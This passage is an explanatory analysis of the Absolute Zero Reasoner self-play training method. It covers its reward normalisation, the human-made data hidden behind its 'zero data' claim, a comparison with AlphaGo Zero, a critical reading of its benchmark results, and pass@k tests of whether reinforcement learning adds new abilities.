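The model now has rewards for six kinds of response, one for each combination of two roles and three task types. Each batch contains 64 responses of each kind, or 384 in all. As in DeepSeek's training, the algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with an average, but AZR uses a different average.

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. AZR's settings provide only one response per prompt for the update (the eight attempts at each new task are there to measure its solve rate), so there is no such group to compare. At the other extreme is REINFORCE++, an existing method that compares every response with the whole batch. Zhao and colleagues chose something in between and called it Task-Relative REINFORCE++ (TRR++). It compares each response with the others of the same role and task type:

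advantage = (reward − mean for that role and task type) ÷ standard deviation for that role and task type

Suppose all 64 new deduction tasks in a step are valid. The solver gets 32 of them right on every attempt, so these earn the proposer 0. It solves each of the other 32 in six out of eight attempts, so these earn 0.25 each. The mean and standard deviation of the proposer's reward are both 0.125. The harder tasks therefore have an advantage of (0.25 − 0.125) ÷ 0.125 = +1, and the easy ones have −1. The update makes the model more likely to write tasks like the harder ones.

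At those solve rates, about 56 of the solver's 64 responses to the same tasks will be right and eight wrong. If the wrong ones are all correctly formatted, the mean reward is (56 − 4) ÷ 64 = 0.8125 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. A right answer then has an advantage of about +0.38, and a wrong one about −2.65.

If all 128 responses shared one average, it would be 0.47. The better proposals, with rewards of 0.25, would fall below it, and the update would discourage them only because solvers can earn up to 1 and proposers cannot. Separate averages for the two roles prevent this. The three task types also need separate averages, because if induction is harder than deduction, a good induction answer should not be compared with easy successes on other task types.

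However, TRR++ is less precise than GRPO about individual questions. When every attempt at a question is right, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. In the example above, TRR++ still gives an advantage of +0.38 to a right answer on one of the 32 tasks that the solver always gets right, so the update reinforces something the model could already do. And if a batch contains an impossible task, TRR++ strongly penalizes the solver for failing it. Zhao and colleagues do not report a comparison between TRR++ and either of the other methods, so it is hard to say how much TRR++ helps.

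The advantages then go into PPO, a standard training objective that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. Many similar methods also penalize the model for drifting from its starting version. AZR omits this penalty, which gives the model more freedom to change, but nothing in the reward discourages odd habits that do not affect the answers. One of the printed solutions switches from English to Chinese and back mid-sentence, much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers did.

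The main settings were the same in every run, for models from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training steps | 500 |
| Batch size | 64 × 6 = 384 responses |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, constant |
| Attempts to measure a task's solve rate | 8 |
| Past triplets shown to the proposer | 6 |
| Longest response | 8,096 tokens |

A full run produces 192,000 responses for the updates, half of them proposals. Measuring solve rates takes far more work, because the model attempts each valid proposal eight times, for a maximum of 1,536 attempts per step. According to Wingard, training a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 60 hours on four Nvidia A800 data-centre chips.

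## Which human inputs remain when the data count is zero

The "#data" column in AZR's main results table gives the number of curated examples used to train each model. AZR has 0, and the rival models have between 2,000 and 484,000. But the column covers only the last stage of training. Every model in the comparison began as some version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the counts exclude the text used to train it. The counts are also slightly unfair to AZR, because they exclude the worked examples used to train the chat versions of Qwen2.5, from which four of the rivals started. Alibaba used more than a million of these examples, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

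An audit of a "zero data" claim therefore has to start when the model's weights were still random and list everything that shaped them from then on. It helps to ask who made each item and whether the training could have run without it. If a machine made an item, the same questions apply to that machine.

### What went into the base models

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on a dataset of 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation. Much of this was web text, which models from the previous generation helped select. They scored samples for quality and sorted them by subject so that Alibaba could include less online shopping, social media and entertainment and more science and technology. Two earlier models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, also wrote material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, which other models then filtered. Alibaba does not say how much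 of the dataset was machine-written.

The mathematical part of the base model's pretraining data looks a lot like the data that AZR is supposed to do without. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of over a trillion tokens drawn from web pages, books, encyclopedias, code and exam questions. The team also used a model to extract and clean up questions and answers from the human texts, and then to write new pairs. Alibaba mixed the training data for its mathematics models into the general Qwen2.5 dataset. The base model's pretraining therefore included exercises with answers, even though it had no separate stage of supervised fine-tuning.

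Those machine-written exercises have human ancestors. Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, which wrote many of them, had itself trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, the two collections of human-written questions that Lambert and colleagues used for RLVR. One of the tests for AZR consists of 500 problems from MATH. They are not the training problems, but they come from the same collection and resemble them closely. (Leaked test questions are a separate worry, which affects how far one can trust the scores.)

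The best AZR models started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of the general Qwen2.5 model trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists public GitHub code in 92 programming languages among the training data, along with tutorials, documentation and blogs from the web. An older model, CodeQwen1.5, wrote additional code, and the team kept only what ran without errors. AZR applies much the same check to its own proposals, so its starting model had already learned from machine-written programs that passed a similar check.

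Hui and colleagues also chose the proportions by experiment. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.3 on MATH when trained on code alone, and 33.2 when trained on a mix of 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics. Its scores on common coding tests hardly differed (49.8 and 48.3), and they chose the mix. A few people's decision about what to put in the dataset thus tripled a mathematics score before any reinforcement learning took place. The developers also judged their web filters by a small model's scores on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming exercises. The tests for AZR include extended versions of both.

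AZR's only run outside the Qwen family used Meta's Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, roughly half of it general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Meta describes using models to filter this text but does not mention using them to write it. Meta trained some of the filters on labels from Llama 2, and another filter estimated whether Wikipedia would cite a page.

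In an experiment, Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training problems near the end of pretraining. Its 8-billion-parameter model's results improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the effect on its largest model was negligible. Outside this experiment, Meta left such problems out of the data for that final phase. AZR improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama model much less than it improved the larger Qwen models. One possible reason is that the models had seen different amounts of exercises.

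A full AZR run updates the model on 192,000 responses of at most 8,096 tokens each, or fewer than 1.6 billion tokens in total. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the 18 trillion tokens in Qwen2.5's pretraining dataset. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, since a small amount of reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but they give an idea of how much the "#data" column leaves out.

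Human pretraining text is getting harder to identify. For Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee, the data supplier DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of those tokens came from rephrasing web data. A machine chooses the words of a rephrased page, but the facts and arguments usually come from whoever wrote the original. An audit of human data therefore needs a category for mixed material, because counting such a page as machine-made would miss the human source of most of what a model could learn from it.

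### What the AZR team supplied

People contribute much less after pretraining. The team chose Python, the three task types, the validity checks, the reward formulas and the training settings. They built the system on an open-source training library and reused part of another project's code for running Python.

People wrote none of the exercises, but the prompts they wrote suggest what the exercises should cover. When the model has to write a new program, the prompt asks for something like an IQ test question and suggests ingredients such as trees, heaps, graphs, recursion, dynamic programming and backtracking. Most of these are standard topics in undergraduate algorithms textbooks.

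The prompts also seem to contain a mistake. The one for deduction tasks, where the solver has to predict an output, asks for programs whose *input* is hard to work out. The one for abduction tasks has the opposite error. The method worked anyway, so the exact wording may not matter much. A run without the list of topics would be a more useful check, but the published experiments do not include one.

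Human-written tests also influenced AZR indirectly. No benchmark question enters its training, but the team used benchmark scores to decide which designs to keep, so the method suits human-written tests partly because people selected it for that. This is standard practice in machine-learning research, and the effect is probably small compared with that of pretraining.

| Input | Human-made | Machine-made | Mixed |
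|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data for Qwen2.5 | Web pages, books, exam questions, GitHub code | Questions, answers and code from earlier Qwen models | Human exercises that a model extracted and refined |
| Pretraining data for Llama 3.1 | Web text, including mathematics and code | – | The selection, by filters that partly learned from Llama 2's labels |
| Language and software | Python, the training library, the program that runs the code | – | – |
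| Form of the tasks | Three task types, validity checks, 15 banned names | – | – |
| Prompts | Instructions, suggested topics, examples of the format | Past tasks | The full prompt, which combines them |
| Tasks | The identity function | All other programs, inputs and messages | – |
| Answers | – | Outputs that Python computes | – |
| Rewards | Formulas and penalties | The solver's successes and failures | The final reward for each response |
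| Settings | Number of steps, batch size, learning rate and the rest | – | – |
| Tests of success | Competition problems and programming exercises | – | – |

In AZR's reinforcement learning, nobody has to write or choose the new exercises and answers, and this is what matters for the supply of training data. One could argue that Python's outputs are not really free of human input, since people wrote Python too. But by that standard no computer program could ever learn without people, and the phrase "without human data" would be useless.

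### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The "zero" in these names comes from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, whereas the first AlphaGo programs began by learning to predict human players' moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used a similar algorithm along with human games and hand-designed features.

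Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting what human players would do, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours. Learning from human games seems to have limited how strong the second network could become.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, did their own audit, in the form of a complete list of the knowledge they gave the program:

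- Its inputs and outputs have the grid structure of the board.
- It has the exact rules, which it uses to look ahead, to tell when a game is over and to score the result.
- The rules also determine how it represents special cases such as castling and promotion.
- The typical number of legal moves sets how much randomness it adds when exploring.
- Very long games of chess and shogi count as draws, and Go games that run too long get a score under a standard set of rules.

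People also designed the network, the search and the training algorithm, which do not count as knowledge of the game. The list still fits on half a page. A similar list for AZR would have to include trillions of tokens of text that Alibaba has described but not released.

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), described the program as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That was a fair description for Go. AZR's name recalls this achievement and may wrongly suggest a similar starting point.

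### Why random weights are enough for Go

An untrained Go program can still finish a game. On each turn, the rules allow at most 362 moves (361 points on the board, or a pass). Even if both players move at random, the game will eventually end with a winner, so the program can learn from its very first game. Because it always plays a copy of itself, it also never faces an opponent so strong that it loses every game.

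The program can also improve on its own choices before it knows much. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, and this search usually found a better move than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search. Near the end of a game, the search can reach finished positions, where the rules determine the score exactly even if the network's estimates are worthless. Even after 40 days of training, the network had a rating of only 3,055 without search, compared with 5,185 for the full program. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher than its opponent wins about 75% of games.

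Now suppose that AZR started from random weights. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has 151,643 ordinary tokens, and an untrained model would choose among them more or less at random. The chance of producing any particular string of ten tokens is

(1 ÷ 151,643)<sup>10</sup>

or less than one in 10<sup>51</sup>. Many different strings would make a valid proposal, but nowhere near enough to change the outcome. AZR has to fill its buffers with valid tasks before the first update, so it would never get that far. If one skipped this step, every proposal would earn the same penalty for bad format, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. Python can reject a broken program, but unlike the rules of Go it doesn't steer a beginner towards a legal one.

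Minimo, a system for formal mathematics that Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, poses conjectures and tries to prove them. Its language model starts from random weights, but the system restricts what the model can write at each point, so every conjecture is well formed even before training. AlphaZero rules out illegal moves in much the same way. This works because formal mathematics, like Go, has complete rules.

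A typical school problem mentions trains, prices or shares of a cake. These English words get their meaning from how people use them, so a model that had only ever seen Python's outputs could not learn what they mean. However well such a model reasoned, it would fail most of the mathematics tests in AZR's evaluation because it could not understand the questions.

Self-play in board games did not produce one broadly capable player either. DeepMind used a general training method but trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, with between 21 million and 44 million games of practice. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AZR's mathematics scores after practice with code suggest some transfer, but the model had learned both subjects before the practice began.

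The closest attempt to train a language model from zero is probably Levine's self-play between two models that began with random weights. Prediction errors on natural data fell, a surprising result that suggests generated data can teach some structure that human text shares. However, predicting the next byte somewhat better is still far from solving a competition problem. There seems to be no published case yet of a model that started from random weights, trained only on tasks it set itself or on data from a generator, and learned to reason well about questions in ordinary language.

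### Two readings of "without human data"

In the narrow sense, "zero data" describes only the reinforcement-learning stage. The team uses "zero" this way, by analogy with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and AZR almost fully meets this definition. The only human-written exercise is the identity function. The prompts suggest topics but contain no problems, and no stronger model supplies tasks or answers.

Taken literally, the arXiv abstract's "any external data" was wrong even for this stage, because the outputs used as right answers come from Python, not the model. The narrower NeurIPS wording is more accurate because it allows for Python's outputs. But Zhao and colleagues kept the phrase "trained entirely without external data" in the NeurIPS abstract, and the title still ends in "Zero Data". A reader who remembers only those phrases will come away with the older, broader claim.

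The broad reading, that none of the finished model's abilities come from human data, is clearly false for AZR. It would still be false under the new wording, because Qwen2.5 was pretrained on both human text and the output of larger models, and training on that output is distillation under the usual definition.

One defence of the Absolute Zero Reasoner is that people also begin by imitation. Children copy their parents and teachers for years before they ask questions of their own, and people do not discount a scientist's discoveries because the scientist once used textbooks. This is a good argument that a pretrained model can still learn something new through its own practice. It is a weaker argument for the word "zero", because a student who leaves school and works through self-made exercises still learned mathematics with a teacher's help.

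In Go, comparing the network trained on human games with the one trained by self-play directly tests the broad claim, because the two had the same design but learned from different data. Comparing AZR with models trained on curated problems can test only the narrow claim, because all of them, including AZR, had already been trained on human text.

Researchers could partly test the broad claim without starting from random weights. They could pretrain several small models on an open dataset such as the one for Olmo 3, leaving out the written exercises for one model and most of the code for another, and then give each model the same 500 steps of AZR. If the gains stayed about the same, more of the improvement could be attributed to the self-set tasks. If the gains mostly disappeared when the exercises were removed, AZR would be drawing out what people, and models trained on people's work, had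 already put into the pretraining data.

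## How to read the benchmark results

The narrow claim, that self-set tasks can replace human-written ones in reinforcement learning, rests mainly on one table of test scores. Zhao and colleagues compare AZR with ten models that other groups trained by reinforcement learning on human-curated problems, and AZR has the highest overall score. The table is good evidence that AZR improves the model it starts from, but much weaker evidence that AZR beats training on curated problems, because the top models were trained from different starting models and AZR's lead is small.

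### Nine tests and one overall score

Three of the tests cover coding and six cover mathematics. Zhao and colleagues call all nine "out-of-distribution", meaning they differ in kind from AZR's training tasks. The term fits the maths tests better than the coding ones, since some of the induction tasks in AZR's training are close to ordinary coding exercises.

The best AZR model with 7 billion parameters started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Converting its published percentages into right answers gives:

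| Test | Content | Questions | Right before AZR | Right after AZR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Short Python functions | 164 | 132 | 137 |
| MBPP+ | Basic Python exercises | 378 | 262 | 263 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, May 2023 to February 2025 | 880 | 175 | 279 |
| AIME 2024 | High-school competition | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| AIME 2025 | The next year's competition | 30 | 1 | 3 |
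| AMC 2023 | An easier competition that leads to AIME | 40 | 16 | 23 |
| MATH500 | Problems from the MATH collection | 500 | 270 | 363 |
| Minerva | Science and mathematics questions | 272 | 47 | 99 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level problems | 675 | 148 | 258 |

Almost all of the coding gain comes from LiveCodeBench. On MBPP+, 500 steps of training on Python programs produced one more right answer.

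Zhao and colleagues average the three coding percentages, average the six maths percentages, and then take the mean of the two:

overall score = (coding average + maths average) ÷ 2

This model averages 61.6 on coding and 39.1 on maths, so its overall score is 50.4. The runner-up, Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 curated problems in mathematics and science and scores 48.6.

The formula gives each coding test twice the weight of each maths test. That is reasonable if coding and mathematics matter equally, but if all nine tests counted the same, AZR's lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero would shrink from 1.8 points to about 0.4. The formula also gives a lot of weight to very small tests. AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 have only 100 questions between them but determine a quarter of the overall score. One more right answer on either AIME test adds 0.28 points to that score, while one more on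 MATH500 adds less than 0.02.

### Comparing models with the same starting point

Grouping the results by the version of Qwen2.5-7B that each model started from changes the picture:

| Starting model | Further training | Curated problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AZR | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
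| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coder | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder | AceCoder (better version) | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Coder | AZR | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Math | None | – | 45.0 | 29.5 | 37.3 |
| Math | PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Math | Oat-Zero | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
| Instruct | None | – | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
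| Instruct | AceCoder (better version) | 22,000 | 58.3 | 37.4 | 47.9 |
| Instruct (long-text version) | CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Instruct (long-text version) | CodeR1 | 2,000 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 48.0 |

When both start from plain Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero beats AZR by 1.8 points. AZR's headline lead is also 1.8 points, but it belongs to the version that started from Coder, which scores 3.6 points higher than the version that started from the plain model. Separating the effect of the training method from that of the starting model would require training Coder on Open-Reasoner-Zero's 57,000 problems, and Zhao and colleagues do not report that experiment. AZR and SimpleRL-Zoo score about the same from the plain model, so self-set tasks did about as well there as 8,500 human-written maths problems, and less well than Open-Reasoner-Zero's larger and broader set.

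AZR looks best among the models that started from Coder, where it leads AceCoder by 6.1 points. Most of that lead is in maths, which AceCoder's additional training did not include. In coding, its lead is 1.6 points.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that models trained on curated code improved in maths by an average of only 0.65 points, compared with 10.9 and 15.2 for the two AZR models. The comparison is a bit unfair, because four of those six models started from Instruct models, and Instruct already scored 37.0 in maths, which left less room for easy gains. The two that started from Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. AZR still gained far more from the same model, and its 15.2 points are probably the most impressive result in the table.

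AZR has the best coding average, but it leads the CodeR1 model trained on 12,000 problems by only 0.3 points. Across the three coding tests, AZR solved 679 of 1,422 problems and CodeR1 solved 669. AZR did better on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, while CodeR1 solved 15 more problems on MBPP+. In maths, the AZR model built on Coder trails Open-Reasoner-Zero, Oat-Zero and PRIME-Zero.

PRIME-Zero's place in the table above is uncertain. *Absolute Zero* lists its starting model as Coder in the main results but as Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the appendix. The appendix is more likely to be right, because starting from Coder would mean a surprisingly large drop in coding average, from 56.6 to 37.2.

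The only comparison outside the Qwen family starts from Llama 3.1-8B, which scores 16.0. AZR raises this to 19.2 and SimpleRL-Zoo to 20.5. SimpleRL-Zoo also leads in coding (33.7 to 31.6), although it trained on mathematics and AZR trained on code. Its small lead in maths comes entirely from MATH500, the test most like its training problems. Both models remain very weak at maths, averaging about 7%.

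### What one greedy answer can show

On AIME 2024, the Coder model's score tripled from 6.7% to 20.0%, but this was a gain of only four right answers. To make the results reproducible, Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each model gave a single answer to each question.

In the most favourable case, AZR kept the two answers that were already right and added four. If training had made no difference, each changed answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and all four changes would be improvements one time in 16. That is suggestive but weak evidence. The larger tests are far more convincing. The model gained 93 right answers on MATH500, 110 on OlympiadBench and 104 on LiveCodeBench, so there is little doubt that its scores really improved, whatever the cause.

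AZR and Open-Reasoner-Zero are 1.8 points apart, and a different selection of questions could easily have reversed their order. If we treat the test questions as a random sample of similar questions, each overall score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is up to 1.8 points, or somewhat less because both answered the same questions. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, since each model in the table has only one score.

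Greedy decoding eliminates random sampling, but a single score is still imprecise. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that larger models can give different answers even at temperature zero, which corresponds to greedy decoding. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem also gets either full credit or none when it is scored on one answer.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much benchmark scores change with the random seed and the hardware. They tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that determines which tokens the software samples. AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 percentage points and AMC 2023 scores by up to 13. Moving the same model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs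 for small tests.

Their study appeared in April 2025, a month before AZR, and covers several of AZR's rivals on the same six maths tests. It is therefore an independent check on half of the main table:

| Model | Maths average, Zhao and colleagues | Maths average, from Hochlehnert and colleagues' results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 27.5 | 25.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 41.6 | 43.0 |
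| Oat-Zero | 44.3 | 43.4 |

The averages agree to within two points, so Zhao and colleagues seem to have tested the rival models fairly. Scores on individual tests differ more. Oat-Zero scored 16.7 on AIME 2025 in their single run but averaged 8.8 over Hochlehnert and colleagues' ten runs, and 11.0 over another ten in *ScaleDiff* (2025). Open-Reasoner-Zero's single-run score of 13.3 on AIME 2024 was unluckily low compared with its averages of 19.7 and 17.0 in the other two studies. If we replace its maths average with 43.0, AZR's overall lead falls to 1.1 points, though AZR's own score might also rise or fall with ten runs.

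Later self-play research has partly adopted this practice. *J-Zero* (2026), for example, averages 32 answers per question on AMC and AIME. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) says that a gain of three points from a single run on a test like AIME "is usually noise".

### Do larger models gain more?

Zhao and colleagues report that AZR helps larger models more. The Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, which they take as a sign that further scaling would help. (One of their tables prints the last two gains as 10.5 and 13.5, but the scores beside them give the lower figures.) They also trained the plain 14-billion-parameter model, and its results make the trend look less steep:

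| Starting model | Before | After | Coding gain | Maths gain | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 | 10.2 |
| Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 | 13.2 |
| Plain 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 3.2 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| Plain 14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 8.0 |

Doubling the size of the plain models added only one point to the gain. Among the Coder models, coding gains show no trend with size, and the whole effect of size is in maths. Part of that effect comes from the 14-billion-parameter model's strangely low starting point. Before AZR, it scored 20.2 in maths, against 23.9 for the 7-billion model, and on Minerva it scored 10.7, below even the 3-billion model's 18.4.

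The largest model probably had the lowest mathematics score before training because it was bad at presenting its answers in the form the test required, not because it knew the least mathematics. Some of its 22.8-point gain probably came from fixing that. The final scores avoid this problem, and they rise by 9.7 points from 3 to 7 billion parameters but by only 2.9 from 7 to 14 billion. Scores still grow with size, but there is little reason here to expect ever larger returns. The 3-billion model also levelled off early on the kinds of task it practised.

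Not every score rose. On HumanEval+, the plain 14-billion-parameter model solved 128 exercises before training and 116 afterwards.

### What each part of the method adds

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much the results suffer. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs on the plain 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
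| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No past tasks in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

All five trained versions score within a point of each other in coding, so they differ mostly in maths. Training only on predicting the outputs of programs produces half of the total gain.

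Training only the solver gains 5.6 points, and training the proposer as well adds 1.4, for a total of 7.0. Given the uncertainty in these scores and only one run of each version, the 1.4-point difference might be due to chance. Most of the measured benefit seems to come from solving a steady supply of checked exercises, which an untrained proposer can also write, rather than from learning to ask better questions, which is the most appealing part of the idea.

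Others have tried to improve the proposer with a different reward. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) used AZR's code but gave the highest reward to tasks that the solver gets right half the time. Accuracy fell by 2%. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a self-play system from Meta that draws its questions from web documents. That system scored 44.9 overall with a reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate, compared with 40.7 with AZR's rule. The two systems differ in many ways, so the results need not conflict, but they suggest that no single reward rule is best everywhere.

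### Independent runs of AZR

Liu and colleagues also ran AZR from its public code on four newer base models. Two were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and two were OctoThinker models, which other researchers built by further training Llama. The comparison uses seven maths tests and four general reasoning tests, but no coding tests.

| Starting model | Before | After AZR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 40.7 | 4.9 |
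| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.5 | 3.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.7 | 7.0 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.4 | 8.9 |

These results are encouraging for AZR because a competing group, with no incentive to make it look good, found gains on all four models, including two outside the Qwen family. On three of the four, AZR did slightly better than a version in which a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the questions. SPICE did better than AZR on all four, but it had 20,000 documents to draw on.

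In the table, SPICE and AZR have identical scores on Qwen3-8B, to the decimal, on both AIME tests, although each score is an average over 32 runs. That would be quite a coincidence, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) later compared AZR with newer self-play methods on the same two Qwen3 models and ranked AZR below the method it proposes. Many of its AZR scores match those in *SPICE*, so it probably does not count as a second replication. But the two papers report different scores for the *untrained* models. On GSM8K, the school word problems, untrained Qwen3-4B scores 72.6 in *SPICE* and 87.8 in *R-Diverse*, while AZR scores 89.3 in both. The gain from AZR training is therefore 16.7 points in *SPICE* and 1.5 in *R-Diverse*.

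Differences like this can come from the prompt, the length limit or how the software finds the final answer. They make large gains over a base model, including AZR's gains in maths, hard to interpret unless the test fairly measured the base model's ability.

Chae and colleagues tested AZR on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Coder models and confirmed that it improves performance when a model has only a few attempts per problem, although the advantage disappears with many attempts.

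### Small models in 2025

AZR had the best overall scores for its size only among models trained directly from Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning. By the end of 2025, other methods had produced small models that scored much higher. *AgentMath* (2025) lists a 7-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, at 84.7 on AIME 2024, where AZR scored 20.0. Nvidia's model also started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B, but it learned from worked solutions that a much larger model had written. For anyone who only wants a capable small model, imitating a stronger one was a far better method than AZR.

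Base models have since overtaken AZR. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) reports that its 80-billion-parameter base model scored 60.4% on a later set of LiveCodeBench problems, with one attempt per problem. The best 7-billion-parameter AZR model scored 31.7% on the earlier set. Because the models differ greatly in size and were tested on different problems, this comparison is little help in judging the training method, but AZR's results are no longer a good guide to what AI can do.

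### A checklist for results tables

- Did the models have the same starting point, and did the same people test that starting model in the same way?
- How many questions separate the two scores?
- How many times did each model answer each question? For a test with 30 questions, ten runs is a sensible minimum.
- Did the researchers repeat the training, or only the test?
- Would the ranking survive a different way of averaging the tests?
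- Does the gain appear in more than one family of models?
- Could the test questions have been in the pretraining data?
- How much of the gain remains without the part of the method that is supposed to be new?

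## How to test whether the model gained new abilities

A model's test score can rise because it learns to solve new problems or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Suppose a base model answers 408 to 17 × 24 in five of 100 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 90. On a test that allows one answer, the base model would probably fail and the trained model would probably succeed, but training could reward 408 only because the base model already produced it. AZR's benchmark scores come from one answer per question, so they do not show which kind of improvement took place.

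### Counting attempts with pass@k

To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. They draw a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the right ones, *c*, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, are all wrong. For a whole test, researchers average the result over the problems.

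With 5 right answers in 100 attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 95 ÷ 100, or 5%. For *k* = 50, all the picks are wrong only if the five right answers all lie in the other half, and the chance of that is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.028

so pass@50 is about 97%. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>50</sup>, gives only 92%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which proposed the estimator above, shows that the simpler one consistently comes out too low.

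Training can improve pass@1 and damage pass@50 at the same time. Take a test with just two problems:

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 right in 100 | 5 right in 100 | 5% | 97% |
| After training | 60 right in 100 | 0 right in 100 | 30% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does six times as well. But it no longer solves problem B at all.

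### The base model catches up

In April 2025, a month before the AZR paper appeared, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models trained with RLVR to the models they started from. Four of its eight authors, including Andrew Zhao, also co-wrote *Absolute Zero*, so AZR's team knew well the objection that RLVR may not give models new abilities.

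Researchers tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts. The base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the six maths tests used to evaluate AZR, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

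Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and followed what happened, using 821 other problems from the same collection as a test:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
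| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards, so stopping early would have kept most of the improvement and avoided most of the loss.

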